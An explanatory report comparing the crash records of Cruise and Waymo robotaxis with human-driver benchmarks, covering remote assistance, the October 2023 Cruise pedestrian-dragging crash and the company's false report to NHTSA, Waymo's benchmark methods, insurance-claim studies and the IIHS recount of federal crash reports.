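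Changing the benchmark can reverse the result. Cruise's first post mentions a national average of one reported collision per 515,000 miles, or 1.9 per million. By that measure, Cruise's 23 collisions would look about twelve times as bad as human driving. Cruise was right to reject the figure, because it leaves out unreported crashes and includes quiet rural roads. But Safe Autonomy also cites a study of actual crash reports that found Cruise and Waymo crashing about as often as California ride-hail cars, not 65% less often.

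### How often the cars got help

Cruise's safety post mentioned round-the-clock live support but gave no figures. In November 2023 The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the operation, reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that remote staff were helping the cars for an average of 2% to 4% of their driving time in difficult city traffic. According to Gizmodo (2023), a Cruise spokesperson then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, which is at the less frequent end of the newspaper's range.

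A session every four to five miles amounts to 200,000 to 250,000 sessions per million miles, with a quick confirmation and a long rescue each counted as one session. The 2–4% is the share of driving time spent in sessions. If the cars averaged 12 mph, for example, they had a session every 20 to 25 minutes, and sessions lasted between 24 seconds and a minute on average.

Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, and said the assistants gave route information and did not steer. If each car needed help for 2–4% of its driving time, an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. This staffing fits the figures Cruise gave, but one assistant could not have watched 15 to 20 cars continuously.

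People may have helped the cars often without preventing many crashes. The spokesperson said the cars often opened a session before it was clear they needed one. If nobody answered a car's request to go around a parked delivery van, for example, the car would probably just block the lane. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023) also argues that the requests look bad but are not about safety.

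Blocked lanes were already a problem in San Francisco. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that its transport agency had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by mid-August 2023. Most of these incidents would not count toward a crash rate. Some cars had stopped for minutes or hours without apparent cause, and others had failed to yield, including to emergency vehicles.

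Still, there were so many sessions that even a tiny share of them could have changed the comparison. Cruise's cars had about 42 fewer collisions per million miles than the human benchmark. If one session in 5,000 or 6,000 prevented a collision, and help was as frequent during the first million miles as in late 2023, the software alone would have done no better than the human drivers. In Waymo's Phoenix tests, the few takeovers that prevented a contact more than halved the number of contacts.

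Cruise could have addressed this by sorting the sessions according to what the assistant's answer changed. An assistant who approved what the car was already going to do cannot have prevented a crash, so the important sessions are those in which the answer made the car abandon its plan. Cruise could have simulated the abandoned plans, as Waymo did for its takeovers, and counted how many ended in a collision. It would also have needed to count the wrong answers that put a car in danger. The two averages it gave include none of this information.

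### The crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and fled. She had entered the crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

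Exponent, an engineering firm, investigated the technical causes on Cruise's behalf. It found that the car correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the software then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged the car's own position.

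The remote staff did not prevent the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, described what is known of their role in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. One assistant in Arizona told a Cruise interviewer about seeing and hearing the bumps. Another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The lawyers could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that it remained unclear exactly what the team saw. The assistants had little chance of catching this error, because the software did not detect that its plan was dangerous.

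A crash count would also not capture the most serious software error of the night, because the event counts as one collision whether the car stays still afterwards or drags someone 20 feet. The police considered the Nissan driver most at fault, so under Cruise's method its car might not have counted as the primary contributor to the collision, even though Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better.

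### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted a message to colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before the company briefed officials that day. Staff preparing to meet NHTSA drafted an answer in case someone asked about the movement. According to notes from that preparation, a company lawyer called the movement the "Biggest issue candidly".

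Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the meeting. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and take questions, but the connection kept failing and NHTSA's staff did not see the dragging. Cruise sent them the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed the written report that the Standing General Order required within a day of the crash. The report form calls for details from before, during and after the crash.

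That report left out the dragging, as did the next one, due ten days after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement, records that Cruise did not include the dragging until an update on November 3. According to Quinn Emanuel, a paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the first report, then reused its description in the second after finding no updates in Cruise's incident database.

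Cruise and the California DMV disagree about how much of the crash video the DMV saw. The DMV says the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video, with interruptions. Quinn Emanuel thought the evidence favoured the employees, but a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive and the firm did not interview the regulators. Cruise's leaders acknowledged that they had not explained the dragging in their initial meetings with regulators, but employees said they had discussed it fully with the city's transport agency, police and fire department.

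Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept saying this for hours after senior leaders and communications staff knew it was false. The video they showed reporters left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on October 2.

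Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to mislead them. In November 2024, however, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The earlier settlement with NHTSA had cost it $1.5 million. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's safety investigation in January 2025, notes that Cruise had ceased operations by then.

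### What outsiders could count

In the Insurance Institute's independent recount of federal crash reports, Teoh and colleagues identified 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Of these, 41 happened in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise had announced milestones, such as its first million miles, but not mileage that matched these crashes, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate. Without a rate, the 41 crashes cannot be used to test Cruise's claim to be safer than human drivers.

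Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in nine of the 41 crashes, or 22%. Cruise's own percentages imply about two in 23, or 9%. The two counts cover different sets of crashes, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Both counts depend heavily on how Cruise described the crashes. After reviewing its past federal reports, the company added details about the software's role or performance to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

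The federal data also don't show how much people helped. They list a remote operator or assistant for all 41 driverless crashes but don't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. They also leave out encounters that ended without a collision, which were far more common. During its investigation, NHTSA analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and only five involved a collision. Matching records like these to the remote sessions could have shown whether assistants were preventing crashes.

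Cruise's favourable crash rate thus depended on the company's own mileage figures, its own sorting and description of the collisions, and an amount of human help that it had not reported. The October crash gave outsiders good reason not to accept the company's account without checking it, though it does not prove that the earlier rate was wrong. The settlement with NHTSA partly addressed this by requiring Cruise to report its mileage every 90 days, broken down by zip code and by whether a safety operator was on board. It did not specifically require the company to report how often remote assistants helped, and Cruise stopped operating within four months of signing it.

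## Waymo's own comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes driverless mileage that outsiders can match to the company's federal crash reports. Outsiders lacked such data for Cruise. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, wrote that they knew of no other robotaxi company that had published such mileage by December 2025.

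Waymo's current figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas through June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported on the update in September. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers going the same distance in the same places, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

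### Turning the percentages back into crashes

Waymo also expresses the 95% reduction as 55 fewer serious crashes. That means human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, compared with three for Waymo's cars. The city figures imply that two of Waymo's crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, with none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

The percentage is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. The 95% interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction lies between about 85% and 99%. Even with an 85% reduction, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be less than a sixth of the human rate.

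The count was also three in December 2025, when Waymo reported 170.7 million miles and a 92% reduction. Waymo recorded no serious crashes over the miles added since then, while human drivers would have had about 20. Part of the reason could be that Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report by the time it publishes. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

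A Waymo crash also has to meet a stricter test than a human driver's crash to enter this count. A human driver's crash counts as serious if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A Waymo crash counts only if the company alleged a serious injury or a death in its federal report and the police report confirmed it. If Waymo reported an injury as moderate and the police recorded it as incapacitating, the crash would not be counted. Waymo does not say how often that happens.

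The other two percentages are based on much larger counts. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024, a reduction of between about 79% and 85% after allowing for chance. They had about 80 airbag crashes against an expected 437.

The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as Waymo's mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, reports that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction for the miles through March.

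Waymo combines all its software versions in these figures, so they don't show whether the newest one is better. The June update added about 61 injury crashes and 100.6 million miles to the December totals. That is 0.61 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The interval for the added miles is 0.46 to 0.78, which includes the earlier rate, so the difference doesn't establish an improvement.

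The reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideswipe or other sideways contact | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
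| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had already found a 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and some of these belong in *b*, the unavoidable part of the crash rate.

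### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo knows how often its own cars crash. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* pointed out that the human crash rate is harder to determine because people do not report every crash. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) worked out the basic method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, starting from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive.

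Waymo takes both from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.

The researchers then count crashed vehicles, for the reason shown by the earlier example of two cars that hit each other after driving 100 miles each. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The national average that Cruise rejected was also 1.9, so it was probably a rate of crashes, not crashed vehicles. Compared with 3.3, Cruise's 23 collisions in a million miles would be about seven times the human rate, not twelve. Using crashes for the human rate would make Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes look like a reduction of about two thirds, if injury crashes involve as many vehicles on average as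 other crashes.

For the same reason, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was properly parked. Police data on human drivers do not count such vehicles either. As a result, the comparison cannot capture a crash in which a robotaxi stops oddly and causes two other cars to collide.

The next step is to correct the human rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. If police records contain only 68% of human injury crashes, dividing the human rate by 0.68 accounts for the missing ones and raises the rate by 47%.

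Without the correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some human injury crashes surely go unreported, so 74% is too low. But 82% could be too high or too low, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo gives no interval for the 32% estimate. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks do not include the correction, so their reductions do not depend on it.

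Last, Waymo adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues at Waymo, introduced this step. The researchers divide the map into small cells and work out the human crash rate in each one. They then weight the cells by Waymo's mileage. If *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in cell *i* and *rᵢ* is the human crash rate there, then

benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

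Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their overall rate is 3 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives 60% of its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.4. Comparing it with the citywide rate of 3 would make it look worse against human drivers than it is.

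In San Francisco, the adjustment lowered the benchmark during early testing, when Waymo's cars drove in areas where people crash less than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser areas, and the adjustment raised the benchmark to more than 30% above the county rate. Dividing the current benchmark by 1.3 would reduce Waymo's advantage there only from 90% to 87%, so the result does not depend much on the adjustment.

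Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. The benchmark is therefore too low and understates Waymo's advantage if its cars drive more at night than human drivers do, and overstates it if they drive less.

The choice of cities has a larger effect on the overall figure.

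| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate does not vary much between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco has 30% of the miles and 54% of the expected injury crashes. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%. The overall reduction could therefore shrink if Waymo expanded faster in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, even if its cars drove as well as before. For a city that doesn't have robotaxis yet, the range from 65% to 90% is more useful than the average.

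### What researchers ask of such comparisons

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing the crash rates of driverless fleets with a benchmark. The recommendations came from a working group that met in Washington in January 2024, made up of researchers from universities, insurers, robotaxi companies and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo and Cruise employees were among the authors.

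The group wants researchers to make the crash and mileage data comparable on both sides, quantify the uncertainty and document every step. Where some bias remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that is less favourable to the robotaxi. They should be careful about drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, since the causes may differ. The recommendations are for cars with nobody behind the wheel. In less automated cars, a driver could take over, which the group regards as a complication beyond the paper's scope.

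Waymo follows most of this advice. It leaves the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks uncorrected, although the police probably miss some of those crashes too. For injury crashes, however, it leads with the 82% rather than the lower figure it would get without the correction. Waymo's researchers gave results with and without the correction in their study of the first 7.1 million miles.

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues also ask for a precise description of how the fleet operated. Waymo lists its cities, mileage and road types, but its safety page has no figure for how often remote assistants helped the cars.

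### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims are a way to compare drivers without relying on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold another driver responsible for their injuries or damage. In the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims.

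A second study extended this to 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, and found reductions of 86% and 90%.

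Swiss Re's results are useful because they rely on different records from Waymo's crash comparison and bear more directly on responsibility. A driver hit from behind while waiting at a light is not usually liable, so the results mostly exclude such crashes. But claims depend on what people can prove as well as on how a car was driven. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, which may help the company reject claims that an ordinary driver would have to settle. The results therefore support Waymo's crash comparison but are not fully independent of the company.

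### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. A careful driver might reasonably think that outperforming this group is weak evidence for taking a robotaxi.

Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, just as researchers did for airbags and automatic braking. It also points out that calculating a crash rate for sober drivers requires knowing how many miles sober people drive, which nobody records.

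The Swiss Re figures suggest that the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's lower claim rates. Waymo's bodily injury claim rate is 8% of the overall human rate and 10% of the rate for the newest human-driven cars, which implies that the newest cars have about 20% fewer of these claims than human-driven cars overall. For property damage, the difference is about 14%. Both differences are small compared with Waymo's reductions.

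Drunk and distracted driving are harder to rule out. If reckless and impaired driving caused half of all human injury crashes but made up a negligible share of the miles, removing it would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower overall, and about 31% lower in Los Angeles, where its lead is smallest. To match Waymo's overall rate, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate 82% below the average driver's.

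Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, has tried to measure this harder standard. He used recordings of everyday driving to estimate how much less often people crash when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, and adjusted the overall crash rate accordingly. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues accept that people will expect automated cars to do at least as well as an unimpaired driver, but they consider this secondary to the comparison with current traffic. Waymo also tests its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It has not derived a crash rate from that model because there is no mileage for such a driver.

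Waymo could also be compared with taxi and ride-hail drivers, who are perhaps the most relevant standard for a city. Waymo describes its service as comparable to ride-hailing. If most of its passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, a comparison with Uber drivers would show its effect on safety better than a comparison with average drivers. Waymo says no public data give crashes and miles for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

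Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, attempted a narrower comparison in San Francisco. Human-driven Uber cars had 15.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars had 14.1 over about a million driverless miles. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 8 to 23, so the two rates were indistinguishable. Waymo looked much safer when compared with the paper's other human ride-hail rates, 36.2 and 50.5, which came from data that Cruise had published.

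The datasets probably captured different shares of the minor crashes, since human ride-hail drivers in one city are unlikely to have had such different crash rates. The comparison is also old, as Waymo has now driven more than 80 million driverless miles in the San Francisco area. Repeating it for injury or airbag crashes would help settle the matter, but Uber or its insurers would have to release crash and mileage data that researchers could match to Waymo's.

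### Who counted the crashes

Scanlon, Kusano, Chen and most of their co-authors work for Waymo, which benefits from a favourable result. After Cruise, readers can reasonably ask why anyone should accept a company's own account.

Waymo answers that other people can repeat the work. It takes its crash counts from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and publishes which reports it included in each category. It also publishes the mileage and human crash data for each map cell, so anyone who thinks the benchmark is wrong can change it and recalculate. Independent researchers, including Missy Cummings, have used the federal crash reports in their own studies. Peer reviewers examined Waymo's main papers before publication.

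Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also describe how a company could mislead people with accurate data. It could test many outcomes and publish only the favorable ones, or wait to publish until a result happens to look good. They recommend publishing benchmarks before the mileage builds up, so that it is harder to pick a convenient one later. Waymo published its basic benchmarks in December 2023, when its researchers had driverless results for only about 7 million miles.

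Outsiders still rely on Waymo for the mileage, which they cannot check, and for a written description of each crash, since they do not see the sensor recordings. Waymo would have to be hiding more than 800 injury crashes for its rate to reach the human rate, and injured people, police officers and lawyers would know about many of those. The count of three serious crashes is more sensitive to how Waymo classifies injuries, and an outside researcher with access to all the police reports could check it fairly quickly.

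An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Their crash rate was 68% lower over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), though the institute counted a different set of crashes than Waymo did.

### Freeways and deaths

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because, Waymo says, its freeway mileage is still too limited. The results don't show how its cars perform at freeway speeds, where the software must detect hazards from farther away and stopping in a lane is more dangerous, so the 82% figure may not apply there. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have published human benchmarks for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, so a comparison will be possible once Waymo has driven enough freeway miles.

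Deaths are harder to compare because Waymo includes them in its serious-injury category and does not report them separately. At most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. As a rough benchmark, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 3.3 deaths.

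If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, its rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.2. If only one was, the rate would be 0.4, with an interval that reaches 2.1. Both intervals include the national figure, but that figure is not a proper benchmark because it counts deaths instead of vehicles and includes freeways and rural roads. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides better ones for the 50 most populous American urban areas.

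Waymo offers indirect evidence about fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also argues that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are leading causes of fatal crashes.

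This makes it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, and the small number of serious crashes supports that. But simulated reconstructions leave out crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as when a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian. Zipper is therefore still right that the question remains open for deaths. That view is much harder to defend for injuries on city streets, where even the 74% reduction calculated without correcting for under-reporting is far too large to be due to chance.

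### What driverless miles leave in

Waymo's 2019 Phoenix tests suggest how much it matters that these miles had no safety driver. With safety drivers, the test fleet had three real crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in 6.1 million miles, or 0.5 per million. Waymo's current human benchmark for Phoenix is 1.32 per million, so the test fleet would have looked about 63% safer than human drivers. Adding the five simulated crashes would have raised its rate to 1.31, almost the same as the human benchmark.

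The counts are small, and the benchmark comes from partly different streets and years, so the match is partly luck, but it is still a realistic example of masking. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix now have 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles, and no safety driver can have contributed to that rate.

Waymo's crash rates still reflect help from remote assistants. Waymo calls this help "part of the reason" it has been able to expand safely, and says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The company does not say how many crashes the assistants prevented or caused.

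Remote assistants probably do not account for most of the difference. Human drivers would have had 357 more airbag crashes than Waymo's cars did, or 1.3 more per million miles, and assistants would have had to prevent that many to explain the whole gap. Waymo's safety drivers in Phoenix prevented at most 0.8 per million miles, even though they had their hands near the wheel and were correcting earlier software. An assistant who waits for the car to request help is unlikely to have done better, especially at intersections, where a crash can develop in a second or two. Waymo's lead over human drivers is also among its largest there.

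This estimate compares different cities and software, and it cannot measure how much the assistants contributed. The assistants are more likely to matter in situations that develop slowly enough for the car to ask for help, such as a blocked road or a stopped school bus. To measure their effect, Waymo would need the kind of sorting and simulation described earlier for Cruise's remote sessions.

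## The Insurance Institute's recount of federal crash reports

Waymo's comparison starts from crash reports that the company files with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. In a study published in July 2026, Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, used the same reports but decided for themselves which crashes to count. Their study is a useful outside check on Waymo's record, although it still relies on Waymo for the mileage and the description of each crash.

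### What companies have to report

NHTSA issued the order in 2021 to help it find safety defects. It applies to 106 named companies, including carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators, but not to private owners. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road at all times. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

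A company must consider a crash for reporting if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. NHTSA wants the window to cover the time it takes to hand over control, and cases in which a driver is unsure whether the car is driving itself. A crash therefore still falls under the order if a safety driver took control ten seconds before it, but not if the driver took control 40 seconds before.

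The order also covers crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, if its driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between others. Waymo excludes these crashes from its comparison with human drivers.

The amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 raised the threshold for minor crashes and relaxed the deadlines. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) compares the old and new rules.

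| Crash involving an automated driving system | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death or a trip to hospital | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report any involvement within one day | Report within five days if a vehicle struck the person |
| Airbag deployment or a towed vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
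| Any other crash | Report the following month, however slight | Report the following month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the robotaxi was the only vehicle, or it struck something |

The June 2025 reporting change mainly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. The automated car was standing still in 429 of the 736 crashes that the IIHS researchers examined, and they judged only 14% of those serious enough for a person to report to the police. Dropping most of them makes the data easier to compare with human crashes, but it also removes evidence about robotaxis that stop where other drivers do not expect them to. A fall in reports after June 2025 may also result from this change rather than from safer driving.

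Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. They are supposed to mark only the words in the description that need protection. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read, and some companies had blacked out the entire text.

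The reports leave out three things that matter for judging how much people helped. They do not give the fleet's mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. They do not record interventions that prevented a crash. Because of the 30-second window, a report that the automation was engaged also does not show whether the software or a person was in control at impact.

These gaps matter less for finding defects. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents in Texas. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the agency was concerned about how Avride's cars changed lanes and responded to vehicles and obstacles ahead. NHTSA could see that pattern without a crash rate, but it would need one to tell whether Avride's cars crash more often than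 human drivers.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues used reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024, before the threshold changed. They first had to remove duplicates, because companies often filed several updates on one crash and two companies sometimes reported the same one. General Motors filed its own copy of every Cruise report, and Transdev, the contractor that managed Waymo's test drivers, did the same for Waymo's supervised crashes.

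| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal data | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would, or might, report to the police | 159 |
| Those with no driver in the car | 105 |
| Waymo's share of these | 64 |

The second cut removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving manually, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to judge.

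In the third cut, which matters most, Teoh and colleagues removed robotaxi crashes that they judged not to be police-reportable. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. Waymo's researchers instead adjust the human figures, adding an estimate of the crashes that people never report to the police.

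A light tap can break a costly sensor and leave a robotaxi needing a tow truck, so the researchers could not rely on the legal damage threshold alone, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. They also considered the type of impact, the damage, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they judged that the crash would probably have gone unreported. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases that remained.

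Eighty crashes passed and 79 were borderline. The researchers kept the borderline cases, which counts against the robotaxis. The resulting 159 crashes make up 22% of the 736. Waymo had 89 of them, but 25 of those happened with a test driver on board. The researchers had to exclude those 25 because Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless miles. They also had to exclude Cruise, Zoox and the other companies, which published little or no mileage.

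### The results by city

Waymo's 64 driverless crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. For human drivers, the researchers divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same urban areas, excluding freeways from both counts, and got 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

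| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 3% higher |
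| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.64) | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's two crashes in about half a million miles in Austin are too few to show that it drives worse there. They are consistent with a crash rate far below the human rate or nearly four times as high.

The Los Angeles area accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's, so it counts for much more in the overall human rate than in Waymo's. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage makes little difference, lowering the human rate to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage to 67%.

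The San Francisco result is harder to interpret. More than half of the human crashes recorded there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Bay Area drivers are unlikely to have so few minor crashes, so police there probably record a smaller share of them. If so, the human rate of 2.40 is too low, and Waymo's 35% advantage in San Francisco understates the real difference. The human mileage estimate for the area also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, and the researchers think this may be an error or a change in state reporting. Using only 2022 and 2023 for the human rate would raise Waymo's advantage to about 41%.

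Waymo compared best with human drivers on the types of crash that are usually the driver's own fault. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human one, and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind at a rate 40% lower than the human one, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. This fits Waymo's own breakdown, in which rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction. The results for cyclists are inconclusive because Waymo had only three such crashes, and its rate could be anywhere from well below the human one to more than three times as high.

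### How much depends on judgement

The subjective coding, which the researchers consider perhaps the study's chief limitation, can in principle reverse the result. They rejected 308 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes. Keeping all 372 would have put Waymo's rate at 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while keeping only the 25 clear cases would have put it 88% below.

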